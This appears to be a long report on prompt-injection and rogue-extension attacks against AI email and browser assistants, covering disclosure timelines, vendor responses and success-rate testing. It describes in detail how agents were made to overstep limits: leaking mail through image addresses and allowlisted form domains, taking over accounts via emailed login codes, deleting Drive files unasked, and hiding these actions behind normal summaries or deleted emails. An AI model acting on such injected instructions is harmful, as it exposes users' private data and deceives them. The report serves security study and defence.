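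Other fake assistants have taken different data. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists AI summary extensions that sent sensitive data to disreputable web addresses in August 2025. *900,000 Users Hit as Chrome Extensions Steal AI Chat Data* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OX Security found extensions that stole AI chats from more than 900,000 people. Those extensions did not target mailboxes, but people often paste an email into a chatbot when they want help with a reply.

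### How a second extension can use an honest assistant

A user who avoids fake assistants may still have another harmful extension installed, perhaps one that has nothing to do with AI. If it can enter a request where the user types them, the assistant's software will treat that request as the user's. Training the model to tell the user's words from a stranger's doesn't prevent this, because the software has already labeled the extension's request as the user's.

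LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes 2025 demonstrations of attacks by browser extensions on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The prompt box is part of the web page, so an extension that can run a script on that page can also type in the box. In Gmail, an extension could use the Gemini side panel to ask for the subjects and contents of the user's emails, even with the panel closed. LayerX disclosed the flaw to Google but mentions no reply or fix.

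LayerX emphasises that its extension needed no special permissions. This is a little misleading, because the extension still has to run a script on the page, which triggers Chrome's usual warning about access to that site. An extension that can run on Gmail can also read the open thread without Gemini. Through Gemini, it can also search and summarise the rest of the mailbox and the user's documents.

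Most people have extensions that could turn out to be harmful. LayerX, which sells protection against bad extensions, found that 99% of enterprise users have at least one browser extension and 53% have more than ten. These figures don't measure how many users have a harmful one.

### Repeated flaws in Claude's extension

Claude in Chrome is a more valuable target than a side panel that only answers questions, because it can also act on websites. Browsers normally use site isolation to keep one website from reading another's data, but Lee, Keum and colleagues point out in *Site Isolation is Dead* that browser agents often have to work across that boundary. A harmful extension with access only to Claude's website might therefore reach a user's email by giving Claude a task to do in Gmail.

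The first of the 2026 flaws, ShadowPrompt, was disclosed in March and didn't require a second extension. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it let any website send Claude's extension a prompt as though the user had typed it. The extension trusted every web address under claude.ai, and one of those addresses hosted another company's component with a security hole. About three million people used the extension. Anthropic has fixed the bug.

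In May, LayerX published its next finding, a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension. According to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’*, the extension accepted messages from scripts in the browser without checking who was running them, so any other extension could give it instructions. Aviad Gispan, the LayerX researcher who reported the flaw, used it to monitor recent email and send messages in the user's name. He also bypassed the step where the user confirms an action. The agent could then delete emails to hide its actions.

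LayerX told Anthropic about the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied a day later that it already knew about it and would fix it in a coming update. That update, released on 6 May, added new approval steps for sensitive actions, but Gispan could still take control in some cases by switching the extension into a more privileged mode without the user's knowledge. LayerX called the fix partial because it left the root cause in place. The Cloud Security Alliance later described the flaw as closed.

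In July, Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) warned that any extension able to run scripts on claude.ai might be able to start Claude's tasks. Techlicious reported the same month that Anthropic reviewed both flaws within a day and closed the reports. Anthropic said that an internal report already covered the fake-click flaw and that nothing outside the company's own systems could reach the privileged-mode flaw. Independent researchers disputed the second explanation. Both flaws still worked in the release that was current when Techlicious wrote.

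Malwarebytes advised users to turn off the mode in which Claude acts without asking, remove extensions they didn't fully trust, and consider disabling Claude's extension on computers that handle sensitive mail. Turning off that mode should make an attack harder, but Gispan's results in May are a reason not to rely on it alone. Removing the harmful extension is more dependable, if the user can identify it.

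### BragJack and the flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the company Forever Security showed that the problem extended beyond Claude. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that his attack, BragJack, worked on five products. In each, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page. Weizman's extension took over that page and used it to send its own commands. The extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to alter network traffic.

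The results differed from product to product:

| Product | Control the agent | Take screenshots | Read local files | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Yes | Fix in January 2026; $7,000 reward |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes | $7,000 reward |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | No | No | Fix in July 2026; $5,000 reward |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | $900 reward |
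| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | $600 reward |

The Chrome flaw is listed as CVE-2026-0628 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Weizman first disclosed it in March, about two months after Google fixed it. It also gave the attacker access to the camera and microphone, which helps explain why the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated it 8.8 out of 10. Unit 42 says flaws like this can be so serious because a built-in assistant has privileged access to the browser, so someone who takes over the assistant may be able to control the browser itself. The Edge flaw was rated much lower, at 4.2.

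For email, control of the agent matters most. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that the demonstrations included making an agent summarise a user's emails and send them out. The Chrome attack didn't control the agent, so its direct effect on mail would probably have been limited to screenshots of whatever was open. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no catalogue entry and rest on Forever Security's own account. The rewards suggest that those vendors took the reports seriously, but they aren't evidence that the vendors fixed the flaws.

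According to The Hacker News, the BragJack findings came from a demonstration rather than attacks in the wild. The attack also requires the attacker's extension to be running already in the victim's browser. If that extension can change every web page, it can read an open email and press the send button without any AI. Hijacking an agent would mainly save the attacker effort, because the agent can search the mailbox, pick out what is valuable and move between websites without code written for each one. The fake assistants that Kahllon found did not need to hijack an agent, and they had real users.

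## Reported cases in which summarising mail leaked it

An assistant can leak email even if it lacks an agent's ability to search a mailbox and send out what it finds. Security researchers demonstrated such leaks in several products that people were already using. In each case, the user asked only for a summary or for help sorting mail, but one message contained a hostile instruction. When the program displayed its answer, it also sent out private text from other messages.

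### How displaying an answer can send mail away

Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To include an image, the model writes the image's web address. The program showing the answer then requests the image from that address without asking the user, as a browser does when it loads the pictures on a web page.

A web address can include extra text after the server's name, and the server receives that text. If an injected instruction makes the model write private text into the address of an image, whoever runs the server gets the text as soon as the answer appears, even if the image is too small to notice or fails to load. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, calls this Markdown exfiltration, and Microsoft (2025) lists it among the methods that researchers have demonstrated against various systems.

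A link can carry text in the same way, but only if the user clicks it. Researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the victim doesn't have to click anything. The term is slightly too strong here, because the user still has to ask for something that leads the assistant to read the hostile text, though this can be as ordinary as a summary of the day's mail.

Developers have known for years that attackers can extract data through images. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, a post on a security blog, notes that Microsoft had fixed the flaw in Bing Chat and Anthropic had fixed it in Claude, while OpenAI had declined to fix it in ChatGPT. The post rated the Azure flaw as medium in severity. An attacker could take only the current conversation from the Azure product, but could take much more from an assistant connected to a mailbox.

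One common precaution is a Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which a web page may load images and other material. The browser blocks requests to any other domain. Superhuman, which makes an email program, had such a list when researchers tested its assistant in December 2025.

### Superhuman: more than 40 emails in one answer

Superhuman Mail is a mail program with a built-in AI assistant, and people can also add it to Chrome, according to its Chrome Web Store listing. PromptArmor, which sells security monitoring for AI products, examined Superhuman after the writing-software company Grammarly bought it. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how the assistant leaked mail.

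In the demonstration, the user asked for a summary of recent mail, and the assistant fetched everything from the past hour. One of those messages, which the user had not opened, contained the injection. PromptArmor had hidden it as white text on a white background, but notes that this was unnecessary because the attack worked without anyone opening the message. The model put the contents of the other emails into an image address, and the browser requested the image. The request sent out the full text of several sensitive emails containing financial, legal and medical information. PromptArmor also extracted partial contents of more than 40 emails in a single response.

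Superhuman's list of allowed domains didn't prevent the leak because it included a Google domain that hosts online forms as well as documents. Superhuman had good reason to trust Google to run the server, but anyone can create a form there and read what others submit. A request for an image could submit a response to the attacker's form, and the browser allowed the request because the domain was on the list.

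Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identifies that entry in the list as the root cause. It did cause this leak, but removing it would not have stopped the model from following injected instructions. PromptArmor also found another way to leak mail from the same product. The assistant could open web pages to answer questions about things like the news, and it could open any address. An injection could therefore make it visit the attacker's server directly, with private mail in the address, without needing an image or an approved domain.

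Superhuman responded quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2025, a Friday night | PromptArmor reports the leak, and Superhuman acknowledges the report |
| 8 December | Superhuman escalates the report and disables the vulnerable features |
| 9 December | Superhuman releases the first repair |
| 18 December | Superhuman releases repairs for other parts of its products |
| 5 January 2026 | PromptArmor reports further findings |
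| 11 January | Superhuman releases further repairs |
| 12 January | PromptArmor publishes the findings |

This proof of concept shows that in December 2025, an email from a stranger could get past every protection in a product with paying customers. Superhuman's decision to switch the features off is good confirmation, since a company wouldn't normally do that over a report it couldn't reproduce. But PromptArmor doesn't give the number of attempts, so the attack might have worked nearly every time or only occasionally. It also worked only if the user asked about recent mail while the hostile message still counted as recent. The account doesn't mention any customer who lost mail this way, or any search for one.

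### Superhuman Go: a hostile web page and a connected mailbox

Superhuman Go is the closest of these cases to an ordinary AI extension. Superhuman describes it as a browser extension for Chrome and Edge, and also offers it as a desktop and mobile app. It can read the page the user is viewing and search Gmail, Outlook and other accounts through connectors.

PromptArmor tested the assistant with a user who was viewing a customer review site. The user asked whether anything in their email would help them respond to the negative reviews. The assistant searched the mailbox, as asked, and found a message containing the company's quarterly financial results. But the review site contained an injection, and the model followed it by adding a one-pixel image to its answer. The browser requested the image from the attacker's server and sent the revenue and cost figures with the request.

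The attack involved no hostile email, so a filter on incoming mail could not have caught it. The user made a reasonable request, and answering it required the assistant to have the untrusted page and the private email in its context at the same time. The same situation can arise with any extension that can read web pages and search a mailbox.

PromptArmor found insecure images in Grammarly's document assistant too, but considered the risk lower because that assistant appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions. It was therefore unlikely to have private data and a stranger's text in its context at the same time. PromptArmor doesn't suggest that Grammarly's model was better at resisting injections.

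### Codex: the same way out, three months later

PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a very similar leak in Codex, which OpenAI had just expanded from a coding tool into a general-purpose agent. In this test, Codex reached the mailbox through an email plugin, a kind of connector, and was not itself a browser extension or mail program.

A user asked Codex to triage their email. One message from outside the company contained a prompt injection, and Codex leaked the complete contents of other emails it was reviewing, including legal correspondence and financial plans. Codex doesn't display emails while it reviews them, so the user had no chance to notice the hostile one. The user didn't have to approve anything after making the request.

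Codex leaked the private text through an image request to a Google form, as Superhuman had. PromptArmor reported the Codex leak on 21 April 2026, more than three months after it published the Superhuman findings. One of the largest AI developers had therefore released an email assistant with a weakness whose details were already public. This suggests that fixing a weakness in one product does little to protect the next.

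HackerOne, which handles security reports for other organisations, took until 14 May to validate the report. PromptArmor published its account a week later and says OpenAI has fixed the leak.

### Notion: leaking a draft before anyone approves it

An assistant that only drafts email can still be unsafe. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* shows why the user's check of a draft before sending it can come too late. Notion, a cloud service for shared documents, also has a mail program called Notion Mail.

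The main demonstration used a hiring document rather than email. A user uploaded a job applicant's résumé and asked Notion AI to update the document. The résumé contained an injection that made the assistant insert an image into the document, with the document's text in the image's address. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but by then it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image. That request sent salary expectations and comments on candidates to the site, whichever answer the user gave.

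Notion Mail's drafting assistant also displayed such images in its drafts. If a user asked for an email based on two Notion pages, one of which a stranger had written, text from the other page could leak. Less data was at risk than in Notion AI, because the drafting assistant appeared to read only the Notion material that the user mentioned. PromptArmor doesn't describe a case where the assistant leaked other emails.

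Still, this finding matters for any tool that drafts replies. Checking a draft can keep the user from sending the wrong thing to the wrong person, but it doesn't stop text from leaking through outside images that load when the draft appears on screen. Deleting the draft doesn't bring that text back. To prevent the leak, a program has to avoid loading outside images in drafts.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Notion through HackerOne on 24 December 2025, and HackerOne closed the report as "Not Applicable" five days later. The Notion team apparently learned of the problem only when PromptArmor published on 7 January. Notion had a fix in place that night, but PromptArmor confirms it only for document edits and doesn't mention a fix for mail drafts.

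### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak: the 2025 cases

The best-known early case is EchoLeak, a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is a cloud service that works inside programs such as Outlook and Teams and answers questions using an employee's email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs found the leak. An employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with other material, and its answer contained an image address with private data in it.

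Several protections failed in turn. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injections, but the hostile email read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links but missed some ways of writing them. The list of allowed domains included a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request, and that service passed the data to the attacker. Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the email contained an instruction not to cite the email. Copilot couldn't send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), but the attack didn't require it to.

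Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use private data without the user's consent. The concept is useful for the later cases too. The text of the hostile email in the Superhuman case might have looked harmless, but a stranger's message should not have determined what happened to the rest of the inbox.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and both made it public in June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning only that it worked on a real product. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Ravia. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

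ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, a cloud service that spends several minutes gathering information and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which the user had connected Gmail and asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee. A hostile email made the agent put the employee's name and home address in a URL on the attacker's server and open it.

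In this leak, which didn't depend on displaying an image, OpenAI's own servers sent the request. The user therefore saw nothing, and an employer monitoring its own computers and network would have seen nothing either. A browser's list of allowed domains has no effect on such a request.

Radware reports that the agent refused the first versions of the attack and that later versions worked only some of the time. The researchers could see parts of the agent's reasoning, which helped them revise the email until it succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, though Radware doesn't state how many tests it ran. The figure applies only to the finished attack, used against one version of the product on a task the researchers had chosen. It would be a poor estimate of how often an attacker's first attempt succeeds, but an attacker could try more than once.

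Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) describes it as a flaw that could have led directly to harm, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### ReLeak, and whether criminals have done this

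On 3 December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, reported three more leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Again, an employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve a hostile email, even if the employee had not read that email.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ways data leaked from Copilot. In the first, Microsoft's Bing service passed the data along by fetching an image. The second used documents that Copilot created, which leaked data when Microsoft's servers processed them. The third used Copilot's tool for running code, which was supposed to have no network access. The second and third relied on abilities Copilot had gained since EchoLeak.

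Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, writes that in the document leak, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Antipov also reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Radware had gone through similar revisions a year earlier, and automation makes this repeated work easier.

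Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code tool on 17 September, the document leak on 11 November and the image leak on 15 November. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That is a fair description of Copilot, but these cases can't show what share of email assistants leak. Cato, Radware and PromptArmor sell security products and have a commercial reason to publish successful attacks, and they don't report how many assistants they tested without finding anything.

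Cato knew of no victims when it published, and none of the accounts of the other leaks identifies one. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims would be hard to find. Someone whose mail leaked through an image would have seen a normal answer, perhaps with a broken picture, and someone whose mail left from a company's servers would have seen no sign of it. The vendors are better placed to check because they can examine their own records, but Ravia doesn't explain how Microsoft reached its conclusion about EchoLeak. Criminals have at least begun trying to influence these assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

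## Reported cases in which a browser agent acted on injected instructions

The assistants in the previous cases could leak private mail only through a side effect, such as loading an image. A browser agent working in the user's logged-in session can open the mailbox, read any message in it, and write and send a new one.

An attacker can use the agent not only to steal private text from the mailbox but also to send mail in the user's name, as OpenAI showed with a staged resignation letter. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome: A Threat Analysis* warns that such impersonation could be especially damaging if the user is a chief executive, a finance officer or a security engineer.

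Many websites let people sign in or reset their password with a code or link sent by email. Anyone who can read a user's new mail as it arrives can therefore often get into the user's other accounts, including on sites where the user isn't logged in.

### One email to a user of Claude in Chrome

On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Zenity Labs presented attacks on five browser agents. Zenity Labs is the research arm of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. It calls the attacks PleaseFix. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes the most important one for email, an attack on Anthropic's extension.

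The researchers sent a test user's Gmail inbox a message that looked to a person like a friendly invitation to coffee but also contained instructions for the agent. When the user asked Claude to summarise the latest emails, Claude read the message, treated its instructions as a legitimate request, and ran the attacker's code in the user's logged-in session.

The code sent a copy of the inbox's contents to Zenity's server. Claude then wrote the summary the user expected, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

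Another version of the attack shared every file in the user's Google Drive with an account the researchers controlled. Changing the user's password wouldn't have ended that access, because the researchers' account had its own permission to open the files.

Zenity also took over the user's accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. It started a sign-in or password reset on each site, and the code in the user's browser picked up the confirmation message when it reached Gmail. The Claude.ai account contained the user's past chats and uploaded files and gave access to any connectors the user had set up.

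The attack could do so much because the extension lets the model run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, on the sites it visits. An agent that could only click and type would have had to open the emails one by one, which is slower and easier for a watching user to notice. Claude's training provided some protection because the model refused openly malicious code, so the researchers had to find a less obvious approach.

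Zenity reports that the attack ran code both when Claude acted without asking and in the mode where it asks first. In the second mode, the user still had to approve a plan before the Drive files were shared, so "zero-click", the usual description of these attacks, fits that version less well. The post is good evidence that the attack was possible, but Zenity gives no success rate, doesn't name the model it attacked, and doesn't identify any real victims.

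Zenity reported the flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne, in two parts:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | Zenity reports that an email can make the agent run code |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports that this can lead to account takeover |
| 13 January | HackerOne closes the second report as a duplicate of the first |
| 27 January | Anthropic closes the first report as "Informative" and rules the second ineligible for its disclosure programme |
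| 5 August | Zenity publishes its findings |

On HackerOne, "Informative" means a report contains useful information but doesn't warrant a fix. The second report relied on the same weakness as the first, so closing it as a duplicate made some sense. But it showed far greater harm, and the duplicate label gave Anthropic no reason to reconsider how serious the weakness was.

Zenity wrote in August that the risks "persist to this day", and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched. Zenity doesn't say when it last repeated the attack, so it is unclear whether it tested the August version or based the claim on the lack of an announced fix.

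Anthropic made the extension generally available three weeks later, on 26 August, and described stronger safeguards. Detectors called probes, trained to spot likely injections, now scan each page or email that Claude opens. If a probe finds one, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion. A separate classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks actions that don't match. This check should in principle help against an attack like Zenity's, because sharing a whole Drive is a poor match for "summarise my last emails". Anthropic also reports that few or no attacks succeeded in its own latest tests.

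However, these defences are general, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Zenity or any change to the JavaScript tool. The August safeguards may well have stopped this attack, but people outside the two companies can't tell, because neither company appears to have published a retest.

### A web page that opens the mailbox

As with Superhuman Go, the hostile text can be on a web page instead of in an email. It can send a browser agent to a mailbox the user never mentioned.

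The clearest evidence comes from tests of Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. The security firm Trail of Bits ran the tests for Perplexity in April 2025, before Comet launched. Its *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes them. In each test, the user asked Comet to summarize a page that the attacker controlled. Comet opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, and sent the contents of emails to the attacker's server.

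Trail of Bits got a browser agent to follow injected instructions using five different pages. The text on the pages was disguised as directions for making the summary, a security check, a system message or a user message. In one case, a trivial change in wording led the agent to recognise the deception and refuse. A single failed attack is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe, because a nearly identical one might succeed.

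Perplexity's head of security, Kyle Polley, said that the work "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch". But by late July, with Comet already released, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, had found another way to reach Gmail from a web page.

*Agentic Browser Security* (Brave, 2025) describes a Comet user who opened a Reddit discussion and clicked the button to summarise the page. One comment contained hidden instructions, which Comet followed without further action from the user. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account and requested a login code for that account. It then opened Gmail, read the code, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could use them to take over the account.

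Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity responded within two days, but on 28 July Brave found that the first fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, so Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave later added that it had reported the problem again after further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

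Polley's statement may be accurate for the attacks that Trail of Bits tried, but Brave's result shows that fixing those attacks did not fix the wider problem. Zenity had a similar experience after finding that a hostile calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer or take control of an unlocked password manager. Zenity reported this in 2025 and Perplexity fixed it in February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*. But Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that after Perplexity blocked access to local files, Zenity got around the block twice.

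Brave and Trail of Bits both found that a web page could make Perplexity's Comet browser read a user's Gmail. Brave was developing its own browser agent and stood to gain from exposing a competitor's flaw, but Trail of Bits was working for Perplexity, so there is little reason to doubt the basic finding.

The same-origin policy, the browser rule that has kept websites apart since 1995, restricts only the websites' own code, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading one site and typing into another. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven browsers with AI features and reported in April 2026 that four gave attackers ways around the policy. They carried out an attack on Atlas and compared it to an advert on a webmail page stealing information from the user's emails. They found the conditions for similar attacks in Gemini in Chrome, Claude's extension and Comet.

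The University of Washington team also found that browsers were generally safer when their agents had fewer permissions. Firefox's AI Mode, which could do the least, was the least risky. Brave similarly asked why an agent that is only summarising a Reddit discussion needs to be able to open the user's email.

### An email that asks for a tidy-up

Sometimes a user wants the agent to follow instructions in email. In *From Inbox to Wipeout*, a post for the security company Straiker, Rousseau (2025) describes testing Comet with a user who had connected Gmail and Google Drive. The user asked the agent to check their email and complete their recent organisation tasks. The inbox contained a polite message from the attacker, phrased like a colleague's note, asking for a Drive clean-up that included deleting some files. Comet moved the user's real files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

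Straiker calls this a "Google Drive Wiper", which slightly overstates the damage because people can usually restore files from Drive's trash for a while. The loss would be worse if nobody noticed in time, and Rousseau warns that the deletions could also affect shared folders.

It isn't clear whether this counts as prompt injection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack used neither prompt injection nor a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), while Rousseau's own post calls it a prompt injection. It fits the usual definition, because a stranger's text made the agent do what the stranger wanted. But the user had told the agent to carry out tasks it found in the mail, so it was supposed to follow instructions in emails. Comet's mistake was to delete files without checking who was asking and whether that person had authority over them.

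Rousseau points out that a model that refuses to delete every document may still agree to a more limited clean-up. One remedy in the post is to require the user to confirm each mass deletion, which would help even if the agent believed the email was genuine.

Rousseau also argues that politeness and a numbered list of steps made the agent more compliant. The claim is plausible, but the post gives no counts from the test runs. The study it cites measured how politeness affected a chatbot's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not whether an agent would delete files.

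### Whether vendors should treat these results as flaws

The vendors' responses varied even more than the attacks:

| Finding | Trigger | Access the agent used | Harm shown | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits on Comet | Summary of a hostile web page | Gmail session | Emails sent to the attacker | Perplexity says it closed the gaps before launch |
| Brave on Comet | Summary of a Reddit page with a hostile comment | Perplexity account and Gmail session | Login code posted publicly, allowing account takeover | Initial fix within two days, but incomplete |
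| Rousseau on Comet | Request to complete tasks from email | Gmail and Drive connections | Files moved to the trash | Straiker mentions none |
| Zenity Labs on Claude in Chrome | Summary of recent mail | The user's logged-in sessions | Stolen mail, shared files, three account takeovers | Reports closed; general safeguards strengthened later |

Vendors have even disagreed about a single technique. In late 2025, Cato Networks showed that instructions in the web address of a legitimate page could steer some browser assistants when the user asked about that page. According to The Hacker News, Google rated the problem as low severity and marked it "won't fix (intended behavior)", while Perplexity and Microsoft released patches. Claude's extension and Atlas weren't vulnerable. Google was following its general policy of not counting ways past a model's guardrails as security vulnerabilities in its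 reward programme for AI flaws. But the patches and the two unaffected products show that the weakness wasn't an unavoidable result of using a language model.

Some companies were also more willing than others to discuss the problem. The University of Washington researchers, whose funding included gifts from Microsoft, had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. Perplexity and OpenAI declined their report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. After Zenity contacted five vendors, some issued fixes and others said the behaviour was intended, according to Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

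Vendors have a reasonable argument for rejecting some of these reports. A disclosure programme works best for mistakes that an engineer can find and fix in the code, and an email that gets past the model is often another example of a weakness the vendor has already admitted. For example, Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that every web page an agent visits could be used to attack the agent. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) doubted such extensions but credited the company for devoting most of its announcement of the extension's pilot to security risks.

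A report can also be useful without leading to a patch. Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report on Atlas, in which a comment on X led the agent to message the user's WhatsApp contacts. SecurityWeek called that finding unpatched too, but Antipov reports that OpenAI had since strengthened Atlas and extended the same protections to the browser features in its ChatGPT app. Both may be right, because stronger protections can make an attack harder without fixing the underlying vulnerability.

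Zenity agrees with the vendors, despite its criticism of them, that these agents are meant to read content from one site and act on another. Its co-founder Michael Bargury told Calcalist that the problem is "not a bug we can patch away". *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), the summary of a conference talk, calls the agents' powers "design choices, not vulnerabilities", though Bargury had called the problem an "inherent vulnerability" in a March press release from Zenity. Zenity concludes that vendors need firm limits on an agent's actions that don't depend on the model's judgement. It also sells products for controlling agents, and announced $125 million in new funding during the week of the conference, so it benefits if customers believe that vendors can't solve the problem alone.

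Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, distinguishes bugs, which vendors fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, "which no patch touches". Borah works for another company that sells agent security. The distinction is helpful, but the quoted claim is too strong, because vendors decide how much authority their agents have and can reduce it in an update. Perplexity did this when it blocked Comet's access to local files, although the block proved incomplete.

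"Known limit" is a fair answer to reports that the model can be fooled, since no vendor has eliminated that problem. It is a weaker answer to Zenity's report on Claude, because Anthropic could restrict the tool that runs code, or turn it off on webmail sites, without first solving prompt injection. That might make the extension less useful for some tasks, but summarising email doesn't obviously require running code.

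After Zenity's report, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 1 September that a researcher had made Anthropic's coding tool run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts after it was asked to summarise a website. Anthropic replied that the tool was working as designed. Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism to approve actions automatically, but its tools and safeguards differ, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to the extension.

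If a vendor treats successful attacks as a known limit, users bear more of the risk. Anthropic tells users of its extension that the risk "is not zero" and that they remain responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, including any messages it sends. It recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, and strongly advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data or on sites that contain other people's personal information. Almost every mailbox contains such information, so a user who followed this advice strictly would rarely use the extension for email.

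## Experiments on how often injections succeed

The demonstrations described so far show that an attack can work, but most don't report how often. Someone deciding whether to give an assistant access to their mailbox would want to know that too. To measure it, researchers run many attacks under fixed conditions and count the successes. Published rates range from zero to more than 95%, sometimes for the same model, so it matters what each test counted as a success and how hard the attacker tried.

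### How a test works

A test of an email assistant needs a task from the user, planted content and a goal for the attacker. A researcher might fill a mock inbox with ordinary messages, add one that contains an injection, and ask the assistant to summarise the day's mail. The attacker's goal might be to make the assistant forward a contract to an outside address. When the assistant finishes, a program checks whether it did. The researcher repeats this with other tasks, injections and goals, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal.

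The measured success rate depends on which attempts the researcher counts. In its browser tests, Anthropic counts only the injections that the model viewed, because an agent may move through a website without encountering the planted text. This is a sensible way to measure a model's resistance, but the success rate across all planted injections would be somewhat lower.

The measured success rate depends on whether researchers count attempts or scenarios. In a May 2026 test, Anthropic attacked Claude Opus 4.8 ten times in each of 129 mock web environments, without the extra protections that its products normally have. Overall, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one of the ten succeeded in 62.8% of environments. The lower figure is closer to the risk from a single hostile email, and the higher one is closer to the risk from a sender who keeps trying.

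An assistant that refuses every task also has a low attack success rate, but it is useless. A good test therefore includes harmless content and measures how often the defences interfere with it. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks in coding tasks slightly less well than its predecessor, but Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile because the new model raised fewer false alarms.

### Training, filters and checks on actions

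The defences in these experiments work at different points between an email's arrival and the assistant's action. Training comes first because it changes the model itself. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, showing the model simulated web content that contains injections and rewarding it for recognising and refusing them. Every product that uses the model gets this resistance, but the model may not recognise attacks unlike its training examples.

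A filter examines incoming content. Anthropic's probes, for example, scan each page or email that Claude opens, using small detectors trained on the model's internal activity. A filter is easier to update than a model, but it has to judge the text before anyone knows what the assistant will do with it, and ordinary work email is full of requests.

The last layer is a check on actions, like the classifier in Claude in Chrome. It compares the proposed action with the user's request, so the attacker's wording matters less. Anthropic's products combine this check with the probes in what the company calls auto mode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. The software does work this way, but both layers could still fail on the same email. An email that presents its request as a natural part of the user's task might get past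 the probes and also make the resulting action look appropriate.

Anthropic's results "without safeguards" come from tests with the filter and the action check removed, leaving only the model's training as a defense. The company never runs Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, this way, and on most plans the Chrome extension's side panel now runs as a Cowork session. The figures still help separate what the model can resist from what the surrounding software catches.

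### Anthropic's browser tests

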